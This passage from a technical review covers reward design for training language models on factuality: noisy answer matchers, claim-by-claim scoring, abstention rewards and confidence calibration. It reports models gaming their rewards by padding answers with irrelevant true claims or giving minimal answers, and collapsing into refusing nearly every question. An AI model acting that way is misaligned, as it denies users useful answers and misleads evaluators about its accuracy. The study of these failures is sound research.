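| Language model | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

On hard questions, the rule keeps 94% of the perfect matcher's gap and the language model keeps only 34%, compared with the 90% and 50% expected from J alone. Most responses to hard questions are wrong, so false positives add many undeserved rewards, while false negatives can affect only the few right ones. On easy questions, most responses are right, so false negatives matter more, and the rule's false negatives remove more than a quarter of the gap.

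In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero during training if J is above 0. If J is 0, the share drifts without direction, and if J is below 0, training makes the policy worse. They argue that when J is above 0, noise slows learning but doesn't change the end result, so a matcher with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as an error-free one to reach the same accuracy. The model leaves out some features of real training runs, such as a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that with this penalty, the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

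### Experiments with random flips

Researchers have tested this by deliberately reversing some rewards. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, and accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when it was below. But after two passes through the data, the noisy runs still scored lower than training without noise. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 without noise, compared with 16.0 at a J of 0.3 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 at the same J when most were false positives.

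Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi also report, reversed all the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing. Both results fit the theory. But Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of about the same size, collapsed when they reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula describes the average direction of training and leaves out random swings around it, and some models may find it harder to recover from those swings.

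How the flips are spread also seems to matter. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that if all eight responses in a group are wrong and all eight rewards flip, the rewards are still equal, so no response gets an advantage. If only one reward flips, that wrong response gets an advantage of +2.65. With 10% individual flips, at least one of a group's eight rewards flips 57% of the time.

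Gupta and Joshi describe a third set of experiments, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training set-up explains part of the drop.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation can make up for a noisy matcher. The experiments trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with more responses per question in the noisy runs. The extra responses brought sharply diminishing returns, and the gap in accuracy persisted. This doesn't quite refute the theory, which predicts that more training steps would close the gap. More responses per question make each update less erratic, but they don't make right responses stand out more on average.

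The same experiments found that false negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of the result with the Python programs. Both results could be correct. In the formula from Rad and colleagues, when J is equal, false positives do more harm if the policy is right less than half the time, and false negatives do more harm if it is right more than half the time. The Python model was right about one time in five, and GSM8K's grade-school problems are probably much easier for the models trained on them. If this explanation holds, a matcher's false negatives matter more as the policy improves.

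### Errors that depend on the wording

The derivation of J assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted and every right one the same chance of being rejected, however the policy writes them. Experimenters can ensure this by flipping rewards at random, but a real matcher's errors depend on the response. The checker with the loose tolerance accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall, but it accepted none for small numbers and all for large ones. A checker that rejects a final full stop will reject it every time. The policy can learn to leave out the full stop, which does no harm. But if some phrase or symbol makes a matcher accept wrong answers, the policy can learn to write that too, and J does not reflect this because it is calculated from average error rates.

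## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A matcher can compare "3/28" with an answer key, but a biography has no single correct wording, and most biographies that language models write are partly right. To train on long responses, developers split each one into claims and check every claim against an encyclopedia or web search results. They then need a formula to combine thirty or forty verdicts into one reward, and the simple formulas all reward something other than the quality of the answer.

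### From a paragraph to a list of verdicts

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and taught at Oxford. A language model called the extractor splits this into five claims: the city, the year, the two prizes and the job. For each claim, a search program retrieves passages that might confirm it. Another language model, the matcher, compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported or unsupported. The evidence should support every claim except the one about Oxford. If the reward is the share of supported claims, the response scores 4/5.

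Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced this procedure to test models rather than to train them. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators divided each biography into "atomic facts", and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of a response is

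factual precision = supported claims / all claims

and a model's score is the average over the questions it attempts. (Factual precision describes a response, unlike the precision of a matcher in the previous section.) ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

The formula gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. It also doesn't penalize omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledged. Claims near the end of a response were less often right than claims near the start, so a model could raise its score by stopping early. This matters little when the score is used only for testing, but training on it encourages shorter answers.

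Human checking cost about $4 per biography, which would come to $21 million for a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, whose scores came within 2% of the human ones. That is reassuring for comparing models, but a training reward depends on the scores of single responses, which may be less accurate because mistakes on single claims can cancel out in a model's average.

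The human annotators could also label a fact irrelevant. ChatGPT's facts were 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant (it declined the remaining questions). These figures give its score of 58.3% only if irrelevant facts count against the model. A program that only compares claims with evidence cannot penalize a fact for being irrelevant.

### VeriScore and what a search can confirm

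FActScore's extractor was designed for biographies and worked badly on other text, because it treated opinions, advice and figures of speech as facts to check. SAFE, a 2024 successor, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search but kept most of the extraction method, and it produced claims such as "3.2 is a number." *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) limited extraction to verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Its extractor reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it can replace "she" with a name. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

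Under this definition, Curie's birth in Warsaw in 1867 is probably one claim instead of two. The example then has three supported claims out of four and scores 0.75 instead of 0.8, although neither the text nor the evidence has changed.

VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and gives the matcher the titles and snippets of up to ten results. When annotators checked 320 claims this way, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% undecided. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the undecided claims into one "unsupported" label. This label again makes the closed-world assumption, because it treats claims that the search results leave undecided the same as claims they contradict.

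The undecided claims often connected two facts. One was that a karate championship had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the championship and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. Another undecided claim was that Japanese people had seen stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which no snippet mentioned. A policy trained on these labels would probably learn to prefer plain encyclopedia facts to explanations of how those facts are related.

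### One safe fact, or many beside the point

If the reward is factual precision alone, a response that makes one supported claim earns 1, while a detailed response with 45 of its 50 claims supported earns 0.9. The best strategy is therefore to state one safe fact and stop. Repeating that fact also earns full reward. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography that repeats "Biden is a human." ten times would have perfect factual precision, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

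VeriScore's final score discourages very short answers by adding a measure of recall, which it takes from SAFE. If S is the number of supported claims and K the number expected of a complete answer, then

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × factual precision × recall / (factual precision + recall)

With K set to 20, the single safe fact scores only 0.10 and the detailed response scores 0.95. But S counts every supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question and score well on both precision and detail.

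One way around this is to decide in advance which facts a good answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight answers per question from the untrained model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported and important ones as a checklist. Part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer covers, so irrelevant facts don't increase it. In their comparisons, rewards based on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall, and the checklist reward had the best balance of the two. However, the checklist contains only facts from the eight sampled answers, so a new answer gets no recall credit for a correct fact that they all missed. Padding an answer with safe claims could also still raise another part of the reward, which averages a truthfulness score over all the claims in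 the answer.

### Adding a judgement of relevance

Chen and colleagues combined three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × relevance

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The middle term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each extra fact add less than the one before. Relevance is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

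The extra 1 in the denominator is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also makes very short answers less attractive.

| Response | Factual precision | F1@K, with K = 20 | F / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 safe fact | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.500 |
| 8 safe facts | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.889 |
| 45 of 50 claims supported | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.882 |
| The same, plus 20 irrelevant true claims | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.915 |

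An answer with one safe fact no longer scores highest, but one with eight safe facts scores slightly higher than the detailed answer. Padding raises all three scores because the five unsupported claims become a smaller share of the total. The first term, for example, rises from 45/51 = 0.882 to 65/71 = 0.915.

Chen and colleagues saw this kind of padding in their early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

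They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different values of λ and μ. Before the reinforcement learning, they first trained it on about 3,000 of its own most factual answers. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
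| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on the precision term alone didn't make these answers less detailed, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator, but it did make them less relevant. Adding the small reward for detail reduced relevance further. The model trained on both terms did very well on factual precision and number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled its answers with general statements that were true but less pertinent to the question.

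Their main result comes from the run that rewarded precision and relevance, with the detail term switched off (λ = 0). The share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points, the number of supported claims rose by 23%, and the answers won slightly more than half of the comparisons. This is a large improvement if it reflects accuracy, but VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the test score. Chen and colleagues ran it with different language models in training and in testing, which reduces the risk that the policy had only learned the quirks of one matcher. They did not have people check the answers because of the cost.

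The relevance term also protects against irrelevant claims better on some questions than on others. With μ at 0.1, adding twenty irrelevant claims to the detailed answer in the example raises its score by only 0.033, while the answer loses 0.1 if the judge notices the padding and stops preferring it. The protection is weaker if the question is about a person so obscure that an honest attempt gets only 5 of 10 claims supported. That attempt scores 5/11 + 0.1 = 0.555 even if the judge prefers it, while an answer with 25 safe claims about the person's profession scores 25/26 = 0.962 with no credit for relevance.

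### Five methods on the same model

Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods, including the one from Chen and colleagues, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They rebuilt each method in its original set-up where they could, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five and ran the same tests on the resulting models. None of the published results held up in full, and in the shared tests no method made the model substantially more factual. The Chen method produced a significant gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies with irrelevant claims removed, and the only other significant gain came from extremely short answers.

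Those short answers came from a method called FAITH. Its biographies averaged three words and 0.6 claims each, while the untrained model's averaged 274 words. FAITH's biographies still had the highest factual precision of any method, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. The reward probably didn't make the answers short, because they were already three words long after an earlier stage of training on short question-and-answer pairs, but it didn't lengthen them either.

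Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. The reward for FLAME, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's. The Chen reward gave its highest score to the answers of the model trained on it, but only because all the other models' answers failed its format check and received −1. Amatya and colleagues conclude that answers earned reward more for length, format or brevity than for factuality.

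Irrelevant but supported claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the Chen method, and the reward rose with their number. In one case, a model asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez said that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. (That example comes from a first run in which Amatya and colleagues had left out the relevance term, but the reward also rose with irrelevant claims in a second run that included it.)

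This shows that the reward has the flaw, but not that training made the model exploit it. Among methods that wrote long answers, 36% was the lowest figure and 46% the highest. Removing irrelevant claims cut the number of supported claims per biography by 11% for the Chen method and 12% for the untrained model. On a set of more general questions, the cuts were 25% and 20%, a difference that is at most weak evidence that training taught the model to pad its answers.

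The run was also too short to show whether the method works. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published 3,706, and updated a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights. Averaged over blocks of 80 steps, the reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. Factual precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. Because the model had barely learned to earn the reward, its results can't show much about the effects of training on that reward. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once in the common comparison, so chance differences between runs could hide a modest gain. One earlier result did hold up, since the released model from a method called FactAlign still beat the model it was built from.

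The findings about measurement don't depend on how long the training ran, and they are more worrying. For methods that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered factual precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general questions. Checking the biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. The Chen method was significantly better than the untrained model when Wikipedia was the evidence, so whether training appeared to help depended on which truth set the graders used.

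The score also depends on K, which VeriScore sets to the median number of claims among the models under comparison, so adding or removing a model can change every model's score. The untrained model's biographies scored 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. When Amatya and colleagues ran the extractor twice on the same responses, it returned identical lists of claims less than half the time.

Two of them also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The sample was balanced between accepted and rejected claims, so these figures don't give its overall error rate. They suggest that an "unsupported" label is weak evidence that a claim is false, and that training on such labels penalises many true statements. The relevance filter had a similar bias, with only 55% of its removals confirmed,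 so the drops in precision it caused are probably overstated.

### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team with a different Chen, proposed a binary retrieval-augmented reward that doesn't count claims. A language model reads the whole response alongside retrieved web passages and checks for contradictions between them. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise. The method needs no claim extractor, which a model in training could fool, and grading was two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

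Padding a response with true claims doesn't help under this rule, because an extra true claim can't raise a reward of 1 or change a reward of 0. The rule favours shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, and the matcher catches every error, a response with 10 claims gets a reward of 1 35% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 4% of the time. But the policy gains most by dropping the claims least likely to be right. Leaving out a claim with a 50% chance of being right doubles the expected reward, while leaving out one with a 99% chance raises it by only 1%.

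The results fit this reasoning. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and tested it with different language models from the one that had supplied the reward. The binary reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while a reward based on VeriScore cut it to 40.6%. With the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward.

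The comparison may make the binary reward look somewhat better than it is. The description of the VeriScore run doesn't mention a relevance judgement like the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent this kind of decline. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any general benchmark dropped by more than 10%, so their method's good record on general skills is partly due to that rule.

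The researchers tested which part of the design mattered. Giving a reward of 1 whenever VeriScore exceeded 0.5 still made the answers less helpful, and so did using a factuality rating from 0 to 10. When they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the policy wrote correct statements that were less relevant to the question. Only a binary verdict on the whole response avoided these problems.

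Training still needed a strong enough KL penalty. In one set of runs, a penalty weight (β) of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers that rarely contained an error, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001, but the model kept its correct claims, so the safe setting probably depends on the model. The trained model also declined to answer many more short questions, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns a reward of 1.

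The binary rule also has a weakness, because it passes any claim that the evidence doesn't contradict. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, it would reject 9 and accept the 135 that the search results left undecided. VeriScore instead treats a claim missing from the evidence as false. Under the binary rule, a policy could invent details about obscure people with little risk of losing the reward, because few web pages describe them. The policy doesn't seem to have learned this, since the tests counted unsupported claims as errors and the share of errors still fell. Longer training, or questions about more obscure subjects, might give a different result.

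It is unclear how far the gains carry over to other models. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained four models with each reward and compared them using VeriScore's combined measure of precision and recall.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
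| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards did about equally well, and neither helped the smaller Qwen models, including the one on which Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported their main result. Luo and colleagues used these runs as baselines for their own method, so they may have spent less effort tuning them. The gain of about 6.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B is still informative, because Amatya and colleagues found almost no improvement when they started from a model of the same family and size. Amatya and colleagues trained for less time, which is a likely reason for the difference, though Luo and colleagues also taught the model to reason before answering and used different questions.

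## Scoring guesses, refusals and stated confidence

A model that doesn't know something can guess, say that it doesn't know, or answer and state how confident it is. The reward formula determines which of these training favours, even if the truth set and the matcher are perfect.

### When a guess pays

Suppose that a policy's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. Let R be the reward for a right answer, W the reward for a wrong one, and A the reward for abstaining, for example by writing "I don't know". Answering earns pR + (1 − p)W on average, and abstaining always earns A, so answering pays when

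p > (A − W) / (R − W)

| Reward for a right answer | For abstaining | For a wrong answer | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| +2 | +1 | −1 | 67% |
| +1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

With the first formula, the usual one in RLVR, a guess never scores lower than abstaining. Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about. A random date is right one time in 365, so guessing has an expected reward of 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining. If all eight responses in a GRPO group guess at random, about 2% of groups contain a correct guess, and that response gets an advantage of +2.65. In the other 98%, the policy learns nothing, and no group ever favors "I don't know" over a wrong date.

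Adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't change the threshold. The third formula is therefore equivalent to +1, 0 and −2, where the penalty for a mistake is twice the reward for a right answer.

Developers can also start from the threshold they want. With 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong one, guessing pays when p is above c/(1 + c). Setting this equal to a threshold t gives c = t/(1 − t), the penalty that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed. It is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but that penalty gives a threshold of two thirds.)

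### The case against right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why language models still make up facts. Their account starts before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, and many of them appear in the text only once. They proved that if a model fits the text well, the share of such facts it gets wrong will be at least roughly the share that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

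Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers tune models to score well on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong. The tenth used a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing invented facts. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

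"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that extra tests for made-up facts probably wouldn't help much while the main tests reward guessing. It proposes that the main tests state in each question how confident a model should be before answering, and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. Some exams for people have long penalised wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. A test that hides its confidence threshold has to favour either bold or cautious models, but if the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every level of caution by adjusting to the instruction.

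The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the historical claim has weaker support. The paper contains no experiment that changes only the grading, and test scores affect training indirectly, through what developers choose to optimise. In RLVR, grading affects training much more directly, because the right-or-wrong mark is the reward.

Some tests do count guesses separately. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often the model guessed wrongly instead of abstaining. This rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so it can mislead on its own. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest is wrong on 6% of all questions, the same share as a model that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest. A low rate is also not evidence that a company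 trained its model with any particular reward formula.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared training runs that differed only in the reward for abstaining. Every run gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The runs used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents along with each question. A language model checked whether its answers matched the recorded ones.

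| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the threshold, as the formula predicts. It also predicts that raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should remove answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Between those two runs, right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6, so about 63% of the lost answers were right, which is within the predicted range. Between the first two trained runs the figure was 17%, which also fits. Between the middle two it was only 13%, below the predicted range, but some scatter is normal between separate training runs.

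Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining. Their main score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, equals the average reward in the run that used this setting, so the comparison favours that run. A hospital might reasonably prefer the results in the last row, while a quiz team might prefer those in the first.

This works without the policy calculating its own confidence, because the other responses in the group provide an estimate. If abstaining earns a reward of 0 and a group has one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.33, the abstention +0.90 and each wrong answer −0.54. If five are right, one abstains and two are wrong, the abstention gets −0.44. Abstaining becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and less likely when the reverse is true.

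The habit carried over to questions from other sets. When the model had to answer from memory, its average share of wrong answers over four sets was 53.1% before training. The usual right-or-wrong reward raised it to 63.3%, and the three-level reward cut it to 20.5%. The share of right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7% with the right-or-wrong reward and fell to 31.0% with the three-level reward.

Wei and colleagues also tried identifying in advance what the model didn't know. They sampled 256 answers to each question, and if none was right, they gave +1 for abstaining. This did slightly worse than the simple three-level reward, perhaps because the labels went out of date as the model learned.

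Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, paid more for abstaining. Their reward gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing pays only above two thirds. It adds or subtracts 1 for the format, and adds the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a stored body of knowledge supports. (This last term can shift the threshold somewhat.)

Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model cut its wrong answers on 300 SimpleQA questions from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The remaining responses were right, which works out to 5 of the 300 both before and after training. The trained model still guessed far too often by the standard of its own reward, since fewer than 3% of the answers it attempted were right.

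Ren and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the reward for refusing mattered more than checking facts in the reasoning, although they attribute much of the benefit to the fact check. Without the fact check, 60.7% of answers were wrong, only 3 points more than with the full reward. With the fact check but no reward for correctness or refusal, 80.7% were wrong. When they kept the rest of the reward but gave −1 for refusing, the threshold fell to zero. Refusals rose early in training and then fell as the model returned to guessing, and by the end 78.7% of its answers were wrong.

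### When the policy refuses almost everything

Rewarding refusals can also lead a model to refuse nearly every question. When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce KnowRL, four of their five runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper. The other two used the paper's learning rate but skipped the preparatory stage, in which the model first learns from example answers. In the fifth run, which included the preparatory stage and used the lower learning rate, the model refused only about 0.2% of questions.

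The reward makes refusal attractive. An answer with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average from the correctness term, while a refusal always earns 1. If the model is right 20% of the time, an attempt earns −0.4 on average. Once every response in a group is a refusal, the rewards are nearly equal, so little pushes the policy back toward answering.

The run that kept answering averaged a reward of about −0.64. Under the published formula, refusing every question would have scored at least 0, even with the format wrong each time. So this run probably avoided collapse because training hadn't led the model to the higher-scoring strategy of always refusing. The preparatory stage may have helped by making refusals rare. In one test, it cut them from 22.7% to 3.7%.

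The KnowRL team's released model had also learned to refuse, although its reported score had improved. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions.

| | Before KnowRL | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Right answers | 9 | 2 |
| Right answers as a share of attempts | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The reported score, in the last row, leaves out refusals. It nearly tripled while the number of right answers fell from nine to two. Reports of such a score need to include the refusal rate, because a model can raise the score by attempting fewer questions.

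A poor matcher can cause the same collapse with a more modest reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model matcher with a simple rule, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. They didn't report the rule's error rates, but rules often reject right answers, which makes answering less profitable. A grader with random errors accepts an answer with probability FPR + J × p, where FPR is its false positive rate and J is Youden's index. A policy trained on that grader's verdicts should therefore guess when

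p > (t − FPR) / J

where t is the intended threshold. Huang and colleagues found rules that accepted between 35% and 58% of right answers to general science questions. If such a rule never accepts a wrong answer, J is between 0.35 and 0.58. At the upper end, an intended threshold of 50% becomes 86%. At the lower end it is above 100%, so the policy should refuse even when it is certain. False positives have the opposite effect. The language-model matcher that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones would lower the threshold from 50% to about 33%.

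Refusing is especially crude for long answers, because it discards what the model knows along with what it doesn't, and long answers usually contain both. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its combined VeriScore from 65.6 to 30.2. When they instead taught the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and leave the unreliable material out of its answer, the score reached 69.1, and 70.6 with further training from a stronger model. However, VeriScore also supplied the reliability labels.

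### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and attach a probability to each answer, leaving readers to decide how much certainty they need. To train a model to do this, developers need a reward under which it does best by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, has this property.

Let q be the stated confidence, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (q − c)². If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

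p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

On its own, this penalty would be easy to exploit. A policy could write an answer that it knows is wrong, state a confidence of zero and avoid any penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined it with the usual reward for a right answer:

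reward = c − (q − c)²

When the policy states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the policy does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability. A deliberately wrong answer can still earn 0, but any honest attempt earns more on average.

The logarithmic score also makes it best to report q = p, but it doesn't work in this combination because its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

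Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a variant of GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets. To find the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

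| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Other sets: right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained with the usual reward may have been at a disadvantage because it was never trained to state its confidence, but asking it to analyse its uncertainty first only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. In mathematics, the penalty cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

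A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it is right 62% of the time and says "62%" after every answer, its error is zero. A better measure of this ability is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. With the Brier penalty, this was 69% on HotpotQA, where chance would give 50%, so the stated confidence was only moderately informative. On unfamiliar datasets, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

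### Calibrated to the truth, or to the grader?

In training, c is the grader's verdict rather than the truth. The proof by Damani and colleagues holds for any yes-or-no signal, so the best confidence to state is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. With a matcher that makes random errors, this is

q = FPR + J × p

With the language-model matcher above, a policy would state 34% confidence in an answer it knew was wrong and 84% in one it knew was right. An answer key with errors has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the model is right 95% of the time and the key 92%, and they agree on 87.4% of questions. A model perfectly calibrated to that key would state an average confidence of 87.4%, about 8 points too low.

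The HotpotQA result has this limitation too. Damani and colleagues used exact string matching in both training and testing, so the error of 0.03 measures how well the model predicted whether its answers would match the recorded wording. Matching the wording may differ little from being correct, since the answers are short, but the experiment doesn't measure the difference. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers because checker errors could make training unstable.

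Some of the theory of made-up facts also ignores whether statements are true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the collection of documents that the training data come from. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem in their later proof by assuming that the training data contain no errors.

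If a grader's errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct for them by solving the formula above for p. They can't do this when the model has learned a pattern in the errors. If a key repeats a popular misconception, a well-calibrated model will state the misconception with high confidence and get an excellent calibration score on that key.

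## Why a rising match rate can part from accuracy

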